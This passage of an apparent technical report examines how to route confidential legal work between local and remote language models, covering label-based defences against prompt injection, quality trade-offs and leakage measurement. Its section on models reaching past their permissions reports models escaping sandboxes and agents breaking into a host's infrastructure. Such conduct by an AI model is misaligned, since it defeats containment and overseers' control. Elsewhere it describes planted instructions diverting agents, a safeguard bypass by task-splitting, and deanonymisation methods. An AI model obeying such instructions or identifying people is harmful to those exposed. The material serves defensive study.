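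These rules make delegation impossible if applied strictly. The trusted model is cleared for the client's file, so it could never write to the remote model, even to ask about filing deadlines. Denning also allows a more practical approach, in which a program's class depends on what it has read so far. A trusted model that has read only public case law can then consult the remote model freely until it opens the client's file.

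After that, every outgoing message needs an exception, known as declassification. PAPILLON's rewriter and PAAC's masking program are declassifiers in this sense, because they turn private text into text that the remote model may read.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies labels to an agent whose planner, a language model, chooses each tool call. If the planner reads one email from an outsider, everything it does next might follow instructions in that email. FIDES therefore keeps such text away from the planner where it can:

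1. A tool returns a result, such as three emails, with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the label of what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the field in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate language model without tools summarise it. The summary goes into a new variable that inherits the labels.
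4. If the planner needs the contents to choose its next step, it can open the variable, but its own label then becomes stricter.
5. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a decision based on trusted data. Data may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Labels have a major advantage over the detectors that most gates and masking systems rely on, because a label on a folder covers every sentence in it, including a settlement figure that no PII detector would recognise. But this only works if someone labels the folder correctly.

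Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The completion rates are for runs without attacks.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
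| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES stopped every attack, but average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. When text was hidden in variables but labels were not checked, 21 attacks still succeeded. A better planner recovers some of the lost completion. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The zero also depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose, so it would have to mark more of them as untrusted and would probably lose more tasks.

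As published, FIDES doesn't protect data from the planner's provider, because Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is trustworthy and that sending data to it is harmless. In the tests, FIDES hid data only if an outsider could have written it, so the salary file would have gone straight to the planner. Costa and colleagues point out that the checks could also run before each query to the model. The provider would then count as a recipient, and FIDES could withhold the salary file. But the user's request is public by default, so a lawyer who typed the settlement figure into it would still disclose the figure.

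FIDES can also restrict the separate model to a yes or no answer, which a policy may allow to be released because it carries at most one bit. But a label can't show how many such answers have been released, because the join of two yes/no labels is still a yes/no label. A series of answers could therefore narrow down the settlement figure. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests.

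Information can also leak through what an agent does. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b started at some other value, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even when the program leaves b unchanged. Similarly, an agent that replies to the other side only when an offer exceeds the client's limit reveals something about that limit. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would be too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading a secret.

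### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has the planner write the whole plan before any tool returns data. Both CaMeL and FIDES build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which pairs a "privileged" model that can use tools but never sees outside text with a "quarantined" model that reads the text but has no tools.

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this separation leaves a gap. Suppose the lawyer asks an agent to send a draft to a colleague whose address is in meeting notes. Planted text in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so the draft goes to a stranger.

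CaMeL closes the gap by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program in restricted Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks this record against a policy at every tool call. In the lawyer's case, the interpreter would trace the address to the meeting notes and could ask for approval before sending.

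CaMeL's design suits data-sensitive routing well. The planner receives only the user's request, so it can be a remote model, while the quarantined model, which reads all the data, can be a smaller one on the user's device. The remote model's provider then never sees what the tools return. The names are confusing because CaMeL calls the planner the "privileged" model, even though the user withholds data from it.

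Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss at up to 30% for systems of this kind, including FIDES and CaMeL. They add that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because the protected agents had to finish without human approval, while the unprotected ones could take any action.

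A more basic limitation of CaMeL for legal work is that its plan can't depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri and colleagues note. A lawyer often wants the agent to read the file and then decide what to research, and a strong planner would be most useful for such tasks. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as this type, but about 44% of its banking tasks.

### Label creep

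Labels only become stricter as data moves through an agent's memory. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, one of which opens the settlement memo. If it opens the memo on the third call, 18 calls carry the memo's label, including any later search for public case law. If it opens the memo on the 18th, only three do. This gradual spread of restrictions is called label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided them among five agents with memory, and varied how the agents could communicate. Labels spread least when every agent could contact the others directly. When four calls per task were sensitive, sending everything through a central orchestrator added about five percentage points to the share of calls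 with the strict label. Systems in which a single model coordinates the work, such as Perplexity's Hybrid Compute, may be prone to this extra spread.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced label creep, as did using more agents, although more agents also meant more connections to monitor. Even the best arrangement did not eliminate it. The simulation probably overstates the harm, because it counts every call with a strict label as a loss. For example, a damages calculation run on the lawyer's own machine would carry a strict label but would not need to be blocked.

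The lawyer can avoid some label creep by having one agent do the public research before another opens the file. Finer labels also help, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that it is hard to decide which parts of a model's input to label separately, because the model may combine them all. Costa and colleagues describe a more permissive approach that identifies which inputs influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. If the salary file had no influence on the summary, the regenerated summary could leave, because the model would have written it without seeing the file.

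### Who can lift a label

The remaining cases need declassification, so a person or a program has to judge whether the text is safe to release. *Agent libOS* (2026) sorts rules for this by what the system releases, who may release it, and where and when they may do so. Its own exceptions cover one exact message to one recipient and expire after a single use. This is much safer than declaring a whole file public, but it requires more decisions.

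Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who are asked to make these decisions too often start approving requests without much thought. Their agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that different agents using OpenAI's o3-mini model completed without any approval.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
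|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document, which means treating it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers any instruction an attacker has planted in the email, so the user has to read the email carefully before endorsing it.

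Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no equivalent for secrets. They argue that it is better to approve each transfer of private information individually than to give blanket permission, because the decision depends too much on the situation. For example, the lawyer might be happy to send the delivery dates to a remote model for a legal question but not for a marketing survey.

A language model can make the decision instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal, which takes its labels from existing records of ownership, such as email senders and document permissions. Summaries inherit the labels of their sources. A program outside the agent intercepts every message to an unfamiliar recipient and passes it to a separate language model along with the relevant private records. That model outputs only "safe"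 or "blocked". It receives none of the conversation, so an attacker has little opportunity to influence it.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected content can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this checker makes a mistake. The proof is useful because it reduces the problem to a single component, but that component is still a language model. In data-sensitive routing, the checker would also have to be a trusted model, because it reads all the private records. Shim and colleagues ran their agents on large hosted models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, so their tests provide little evidence of how well a small local model would do.

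FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. However, none of these tasks involved requests for sensitive information. The checker is instructed to block anything derived from a protected record, even indirectly. By that standard, it should block the lawyer's general question about late delivery, which comes from the client's file. A checker for delegation would have to decide which derived facts are harmless, the same judgment that is so difficult for rewriters.

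Agent libOS takes a more cautious approach. It lets a classifier veto a release or refer it to someone else but never approve one.

### What the remote model sends back

The Bell–LaPadula rules protect secrets but don't restrict incoming information, so they allow a remote model's reply to enter the client's file unchecked. That reply might contain instructions the remote model picked up from a web page, or harmful text the model wrote itself. The local side should therefore label every reply as untrusted, no matter how capable the model that wrote it is.

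FIDES and CaMeL do not label the planner's output as untrusted, because both assume that the planner is honest. If the planner is an untrusted remote model, even a plan that was harmful from the start will pass the integrity check. Labelling the plan as untrusted would fix this, but a person would then have to approve every consequential action. The rule about permitted readers still works, because it applies regardless of why the planner sends something. As Costa and colleagues note, this rule doesn't stop an attack by itself, but it limits the damage.

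Instructions in incoming text are a serious risk for an agent without such protection. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Kolluri and colleagues found that planted instructions diverted a basic agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia reduced this to zero by hiding the untrusted text in variables. However, the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needed to read the hidden text. In delegation, the purpose of the request is to get a reply, so somebody has to read it.

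A sensible compromise is to have a local model with no tools read the reply and add it to the draft. If that model follows an instruction planted in the reply, it can spoil the draft but can't send an email or open another file. When the reply should have a simple format, such as a number or a list of citations, the device can reject anything else. PAAC's fixed registry also limits the damage.

Follow-up questions can be harder to guard against than planted instructions, because they may look like a normal part of the work. Shim and colleagues tested attacks that used only ordinary-looking requests. Under these attacks, a defence based on a carefully written prompt leaked 44% to 76% of the sensitive items, compared with 2% to 3% under the attacks its designers had prepared it for. FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% across all the attacks in their tests. Labels help here because an answer drawn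 from the client's interview keeps the interview's label, however innocent the question seems.

Labels also can't show whether a reply is correct. In their tests, Costa and colleagues did not count planted text as a real attack if it changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's actions, yet in a legal brief the wording is what matters. *Among Us* (2026) tested four ways of making a model malicious within a group of collaborating models, and all four lowered the group's performance across ten datasets. The lawyer therefore still has to check the cases and arguments the remote model supplies.

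### Models that reach past their permissions

Labels control only the data that passes through the software that tracks the labels. If a remote model can run commands on the lawyer's computer or log in to the firm's cloud storage, it may be able to get the client's file without anyone sending it. When the model itself isn't trusted, withholding text helps only if the model can't get the same text some other way.

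Recent models sometimes access files and systems they shouldn't. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, and read files outside it. An outside partner observed the incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Gregory and colleagues cite a more serious incident in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability to get into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

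Newer models may be better behaved. Pogorelec (2026) reports an improvement in Mythos 5.2 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found this improvement in controlled tests. But an office where people keep passwords in a shared folder may give a model easier opportunities to misbehave than a test does.

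*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding labels on top of least-privilege access control, which gives each component only the permissions it needs. For the lawyer, least privilege means giving the remote agent a folder of public case law instead of the whole drive, and keeping the firm's passwords out of any account the agent can use. The operating system should enforce these limits, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Narrow access may also help in court, since the Kansas judge treated giving an agent access to a folder as submitting the documents in it.

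## How much quality the routing recovers

A routed system's score means little without the scores of the two models it combines. A system that scores 85 has achieved almost nothing if the local model scores 84 by itself. A more useful measure is the share of the gap between the two models that the system closes:

recovered share = (routed score − local-only score) / (unrestricted remote score − local-only score).

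The local-only score is for the trusted model working alone, and the unrestricted remote score is for the untrusted model when it sees the whole request. A share of 100% means the routed answers are as good as if the user had sent everything. A share of zero means the user could have had the same quality by using only the trusted model and disclosing nothing. A negative share means that consulting the remote model made the answers worse, even though the user gave up some privacy.

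### The share in published results

Few papers report this share, but their published scores are enough to work it out.

| System and test | Local only | Routed | Unrestricted remote | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON, PUPA | 81.5 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 60% |
| Private items blanked out, PUPA | 81.5 | 77.2 | 88.2 | −64% |
| *Need to Know* rewriter, medical questions | 60.7 | 66.7 | 79.5 | 32% |
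| PAPILLON, medical questions | 60.7 | 49.2 | 79.5 | −61% |
| PRISM, four topics | 5.09 | 6.88 | 8.14 | 59% |

The first four rows use Llama 3.1 8B as the local model. On PUPA, blanking out the private items and sending the rest to GPT-4o-mini gave worse results than using Llama alone and sending nothing.

PAPILLON's 60% is unreliable because the whole gap is only 6.7 points. A routed score two points lower or higher would have made the share 30% or 90%, respectively.

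The source of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues sent the same rewritten requests to other remote models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 64.3 on the original queries. The formula doesn't apply here, because the remote model is weaker than Llama. Yet Llama scored 83.8 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's help, 2.3 points more than it did alone. The difference could be chance, or Llama may benefit from having any draft to revise or from the optimised instructions. If it does, part of PAPILLON's gain has nothing to do with the remote model's ability. A fairer baseline would have the local model write a draft and revise it by itself.

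PRISM's 59% includes the harmless general-knowledge prompts, which make up a quarter of the test. If the gate sent all of them to the remote model unchanged, and the gap between the models was the same on every topic, these prompts would account for 25 of the 59 percentage points. The share on the other three topics would then be about 45%. This correction is rough because Zhan and colleagues don't give scores by topic.

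These shares can't be ranked against each other because the tests measure different things. PUPA and PRISM rely on language-model judges with different instructions, while the medical test counts correct multiple-choice answers. The shares also don't show how large each gap was. PAPILLON's 60% on PUPA is four points, while the 32% on medical questions is six.

The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the local model, even within one test. On the medical questions, the *Need to Know* rewriter recovered 16% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 46% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32% with Llama.

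### Where the quality is lost

Some of the loss comes directly from privacy, because the remote model lacks facts it needs. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) gives an idea of how much private facts can improve answers. It tests a design in which the local and remote models write the answer jointly, but only the local model reads the private context. Together they scored 59.6% on one benchmark, compared with 44.5% for the better of the two alone. The version tested had no privacy defence, and adding one lowers accuracy.

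PAAC, the agent that plans with placeholders, loses quality for a similar reason. When it masks standard identifiers, it recovers about 44% of the gap on airline tasks, using its unmasked version as a stand-in for an unrestricted remote model. Yuan and colleagues argue that freely rewriting the request would hurt an agent more than placeholders do, because rewriting removes the structure the remote model needs to call tools precisely.

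Response quality can also drop because the local model writes a poor request. One PUPA user wanted a paraphrase of a short message about a customer's clothes. PAPILLON asked the remote model to paraphrase "the message about a customer's attire and a suit for sale" but didn't include the message, so the remote model could only make one up.

Finally, the local model may misuse a good answer. Huang and colleagues used the same trained rewriter with all three local models, so GPT-4o received the same medical questions each time, but the final scores were 41.2%, 62.0% and 66.7%. Most of this difference must have arisen after GPT-4o replied, when the local model combined the reply with the original question. The smallest model would probably have done better to pass on GPT-4o's choice unchanged, since masking identifiers with Presidio and using GPT-4o's reply as the final answer scored 64.2%.

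PAPILLON's fall from 60.7% to 49.2% on the medical questions probably has two causes: the remote model received a poor question, and Llama misused the reply. Llama saw the original question both times, so it must have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 11.5% of the questions after reading the remote reply. Missing details don't fully explain this, because PAPILLON's rewrites kept 61.7% of the essential details, while PUFT, another rewriting method in the same test, kept only 41.9% and still scored 62.8%. Distorting a question plausibly does more harm than making it vague, because the remote model then gives a confident answer that fits a different patient, rather than a general reply that the local model can ignore.

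### Dividing long documents

A request about a long document is hard to rewrite because the local model may fail to identify which of 200 pages matter. In *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman et al., 2025), the local model reads the document while the remote model directs the work without seeing it. The paper's goal was to cut the remote model's bill, and it does not address privacy, but a privacy system would divide the work the same way.

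The first design, called Minion, was a free-form chat between the two models. It worked poorly when the remote model gave complicated instructions about long texts. In small experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, splitting an instruction into separate requests improved performance by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered performance by 13% on a simple extraction task.

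Their improved version, MinionS, avoids both problems:

1. The remote model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015.
2. The local model runs these small jobs in parallel. If a piece doesn't contain the answer, it says so, and the program discards the result.
3. The remote model reads the remaining results and either answers or writes another round of jobs.

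The table gives accuracy on financial reports, health records and scientific papers, with Llama 8B as the local model and GPT-4o as the remote one.

| Method | Financial reports | Health records | Scientific papers | Average | Remote cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 82.6% | 74.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama alone | 32.6% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 44.4% | $0 |
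| Chat (Minion) | 80.4% | 63.5% | 45.0% | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Small jobs (MinionS) | 80.4% | 74.0% | 58.2% | 70.9% | $0.042 |

Narayan and colleagues report that the chat recovers 87% of GPT-4o's performance and the small jobs recover 97.9%. These are ratios of raw accuracy, and by that measure Llama alone would recover 61%. They also mistakenly describe the 87% as the share of the quality gap that the chat closes. By the recovered-share formula, the chat closes 66% of the gap and the small jobs close 95%.

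The small jobs still do very well, at less than a fifth of the cost. The chat did much worse on scientific papers than its average suggests, scoring nearly nine points below Llama alone. The stronger model scored only six points above Llama there, so the chat's recovered share was −147%.

For a lawyer, 95% is an upper limit, because it assumes that every extract may leave the device. The extracts are the passages that answer the question, which in a client's file are often the most sensitive. The settings that improve accuracy also send more text. Cutting the document into smaller pieces added 11.7 points but multiplied the remote model's input by 2.4. Asking 16 questions per round instead of one added up to 14 points and doubled the input. A privacy system would have to mask or drop some of these extracts, and nobody has measured how much of the 95% would remain.

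### How far open-weight models are behind

All these methods assume that the trusted model is much weaker than the untrusted one. That gap has narrowed, because anyone with enough hardware can now download and run a model close to the best.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

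Other estimates are mostly longer:

| Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same study, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* | 6–18 months |

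The difference between results on public and private benchmarks is the most worrying entry for a buyer. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, deliberately or not, so public scores may overstate how well it will handle a client's file, which is more like a private test.

The gap between open and closed models shrank at first, but it is not clear that it is still shrinking. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, *are open models catching up*, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only slightly closer at its own release. Mozilla is more optimistic. It estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends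 held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends like these seldom hold exactly.

### What fits on a laptop

The lawyer's laptop can't run any of these leading models. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take up about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each, so it would need at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Consumer hardware can run only a few billion parameters, according to *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

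Small models have improved too, especially when they reason before answering. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 78.8% correctly when it replied directly and 86.2% when it reasoned first. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 88.4% without reasoning. But the small model's reasoning took 81 seconds per question on a data-centre chip and would probably take longer on a laptop.

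HARISSA reduces this delay by training the model so that its internal numbers indicate whether an answer is likely to be right. The model answers directly first and reasons at length only if the direct answer looks wrong. On MedQA, it reasoned at length on 29% of the questions and answered 85.7% of all questions correctly, taking an average of 33 seconds per question. It can also pass a question to a person when its final answer looks wrong. Passing on 8.7% of the questions removed 32% of the wrong answers and left roughly one question in ten answered wrongly.

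A routing system could use the same check to keep the local answer when it looks right. This might have prevented some of PAPILLON's losses on medical questions. Alkiek and colleagues designed HARISSA to work without remote models and did not test this use of the check.

### Hosting a large model in-house

A firm that wants better answers than a model on a laptop can produce may route its hard requests to a closed model or run a large open-weight model on its own server.

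| | Small model on a laptop | Routing to a closed model | Large open-weight model on the firm's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little beyond the laptop | A charge for each token | High fixed cost, little for each extra request |
| Quality | Weakest on hard requests | Usually between local and remote, sometimes below local | A few months behind the best, but with the whole file |
| Exposure to the provider | None | Whatever the gate and rewriter let through | None |

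The cost comparison depends mainly on volume. Alkiek and colleagues give a frontier model's price as $50 per million output tokens. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour, or $14,400 for a 30-day month, the firm would have to buy 288 million output tokens a month, ignoring input charges, before the server became cheaper. That is enough for 72,000 briefs of 3,000 words, each using about 4,000 tokens and costing 20 cents. A small firm won't write that many, but agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a single draft does. Privacy measures such as the disguises of Wang and colleagues also add to the bill.

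Users can give the in-house model all the sensitive details, which can help the quality of its answers. It can read the exact wording of the disputed clause and the client's lowest settlement figure. A remote model that is three months newer but receives only "a clause on late delivery" may well give worse advice. No published test compares the two options directly, so how often this happens is unknown.

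Running the model on an in-house server keeps data away from the model provider, but the firm then has to protect the server itself. If it rents the machine, it also has to trust the cloud company. The model could still follow instructions planted in a document, or behave badly without them. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with full details of the training data, so a firm can't easily check what its model learned.

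Rules and contracts also affect the choice of model. Alkiek and colleagues cite a 2024 American Bar Association opinion that lawyers may not put client confidences into a self-learning AI tool without the client's informed consent. A model on the firm's server that doesn't learn from its inputs seems to avoid this problem. A contract with a closed provider can also cover confidential data, but it requires legal review and technical staff that many small organisations lack.

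Routing is the better choice when a firm has few hard requests and their difficulty depends little on the private facts, such as researching the law of late delivery or writing a template that the local model can fill in. In-house hosting is better for large volumes of work in which the private facts decide the answer, such as reviewing thousands of client documents or arguing from the wording of a contract. A laptop model should be enough for simple, repetitive jobs like rewording an email.

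The hardest case is a very long task on confidential files. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks of up to eight hours, but that only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve. Routing one of these longer tasks to a closed model would mean masking the results of hundreds of tool calls, and each one could leak data or lose a detail. If the work isn't urgent, the firm might do better to wait about four months for an open model that can do it in-house.

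## How leakage is measured and why low figures mislead

Routing tasks to a closed model is a reasonable alternative to hosting a model in-house only if little sensitive data leaks. Several of the systems described so far have reported leak rates below 10%, but their designers counted leaks differently. Some searched the outgoing text only for the exact words of each secret, while others also counted paraphrases, facts a reader could infer, or clues that together identify someone.

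### Four leaks in one message

Suppose the lawyer's client is Northshore Ferries, which runs the only car ferry to a small island in Washington State. It lost its summer season because two Halden engines arrived eleven weeks late. The owner, Ruth Adler, has been taking sertraline for depression ever since and would settle for $400,000. The local model rewrites the request like this:

> Draft a counter-offer for the company that runs the only car ferry to a small island in Washington State. The company lost its summer season because two Halden engines arrived eleven weeks late. The owner has been taking sertraline ever since and would accept four hundred thousand dollars.

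The original contains five secrets: the company's name, the owner's name, the engine maker's name, the depression and the settlement figure. Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of leak, and the rewrite contains all of them. The last column gives the leak rate if a researcher counts the kind of leak in that row and every kind above it.

| Kind of leak | Example in the rewrite | Leak rate |
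|---|---|---|
| Direct: copied word for word | "Halden" | 20% |
| Semantic: the same fact in other words | "four hundred thousand dollars" | 40% |
| Inferential: a reader can work the fact out | Sertraline is an antidepressant | 60% |
| Combination: several clues together identify someone | Only one company runs that ferry, and public records name its owner | 100% |

In their tests of PAAC, Yuan and colleagues used a program to search for the exact text of each item, so their method would give this message a leak rate of 20%. The detector used for the headline leak rate in *Need to Know* also compares meanings, so it would probably find the settlement figure too. Neither method would detect that the message identifies the client.

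### A finer audit of rewritten requests

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to check the output of their own rewriter and three other systems for all four kinds of leak. The table shows the share of rewrites in which GPT-4o-mini found each kind.

| System | Direct | Semantic | Inferential | Combination | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 51.8% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 34.6% | 86.2% |
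| PAPILLON | 15.8% | 4.2% | 12.8% | 50.8% | 76.4% |
| PUFT | 21.0% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 39.2% | 70.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter | 23.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 39.6% | 68.4% |

Combined clues were the most common kind of leak for every method except Presidio. PAPILLON had the fewest direct leaks but the most leaks through combined clues. It reworded requests heavily but kept enough of the surrounding facts to narrow down who was asking.

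The audit flagged 68.4% of the trained rewriter's rewrites, far above its headline rates of 8.0% for general requests and 4.2% for medical ones. But the headline rates count only listed details that the task didn't need. The audit's judge used that list only as a hint, so it could also flag a symptom that the remote model needed for a diagnosis. The audit therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of the rewrites disclosed something unnecessary.

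One small model also made the verdicts, and Huang and colleagues report no human check of them. At least one row of the table contains an error. PUFT's four rates add up to 70.1%, but 6.9% of its rewrites had two or more kinds of leak, so the rates should add up to at least 77.3%. By Huang and colleagues' own figures, their rewriter had a combined rate of direct and semantic leaks of 25.2%, compared with 20.0% for PAPILLON, although they say their rewriter's rate was the lowest.

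The direct leaks are worrying even on a lenient reading. The judge found details copied almost word for word in 23% of the trained rewriter's outputs, roughly three times the higher of its two headline rates. The judge also scored each output for usefulness and for the risk of identifying someone, and only 11.2% of them were both useful and low in risk.

### The same systems on new tasks

PAPILLON and PRISM did much worse when Yuan and colleagues tested them against PAAC on agent tasks. PAPILLON leaked 85.4% to 95.5% of the private items in users' queries, and PRISM leaked 26.7% to 56.4%. PAAC leaked 5.6% to 20.2% when it planned one step at a time.

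These results don't refute PAPILLON's original figure of 7.5%, which came from chat queries, such as requests for a cover letter, where the remote model can often do without the names. An airline agent has to give the booking tool a real reservation code. PAAC can send a placeholder and restore the code on the device, but PAPILLON has no table for restoring it, and a rewrite that hides the code may make the tool call impossible. Yuan and colleagues also used a local model with four billion parameters instead of eight, adapted PAPILLON and PRISM to call tools, and drew up the list of private items differently. PRISM's designers had not published a leak rate.

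Adapting a system can greatly change its leak rate. On trivia questions, PRISM leaked 7.1% of the private items in its usual form but 53.0% when Yuan and colleagues adapted it to work in repeated steps.

The results show that a leak rate measured on one task is a poor predictor of the rate on another. The table lists PAPILLON's leak rates, all measured per item.

| Test | Local model | Items leaked |
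|---|---|---|
| General requests, Huang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0% |
| Chat queries, PAPILLON's designers | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% |
| Medical questions, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7% |
| General requests, Huang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% |
| Numbers in school arithmetic, Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 78.2% |
| Agent tasks, Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 85.4–95.5% |

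A law firm that chose PAPILLON for its 7.5% leakage rate and then used it in an agent could underestimate its leakage by a factor of more than ten.

PAAC's own leakage rate varies almost as much. It leaked none of the names in puzzles about family relationships, 13.4% of the numbers in school arithmetic and 42.0% of the private items in trivia questions. Ordinary pattern matching leaked 39.4% of the names but only 6.3% of the trivia items, so which system leaked less depended on the kind of data. The paper's main text compares the systems on names and numbers, where PAAC looks good or at least competitive, and puts the trivia result in an appendix.

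### What redacted text still reveals

The judge in the *Need to Know* audit only gave an opinion on whether clues could identify someone, but other researchers have carried out the attack. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered through ordinary text, as Wen and Li recount in *AgentDoxx* (2026). According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, and the main change is that using them has become cheap.

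*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could learn from a collection of redacted records. The attacker already knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the person's record. A search program looks for the record that best matches each fact, and the attacker selects the record with the most matches. A language model then compares this record with the person's original one, claim by claim.

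On patient descriptions from medical exam questions, Microsoft's Azure tool for removing PII left 74% of the information recoverable, compared with 85% when nothing was redacted. The tool therefore removed only about an eighth of what an attacker could learn. The attacker still found the right record 79% of the time, down from 92% without redaction.

The 74% figure covers everything in the record, including facts few patients would mind sharing, so it is not the share of secrets that leaked. Xin and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound on leakage, because a better attacker might recover more. A method with low measured leakage may therefore still be unsafe, though a high figure is good evidence that the method fails.

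Word overlap, a common way to test redaction, gave the redacted records a score of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect privacy. It gave the untouched records 0.71. A measure that scores unprotected records this high can make almost any method look private.

Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o reduced the recoverable information to 47%, but a model answering the exam questions from the rewritten descriptions got 62% right instead of 69%.

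### From clues to a name

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which provided real material for such attacks. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Some of these works had several authors, so not every link identified one person. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless.

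Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews and judged that they had identified nine. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those names, so the researchers also built a test with known answers. They chose 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. They then gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

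People who link their real names to a forum account are not trying to hide, so the 67% figure is probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. The precision is more worrying, because an attacker who is right nine times out of ten can act on the results without checking each one by hand.

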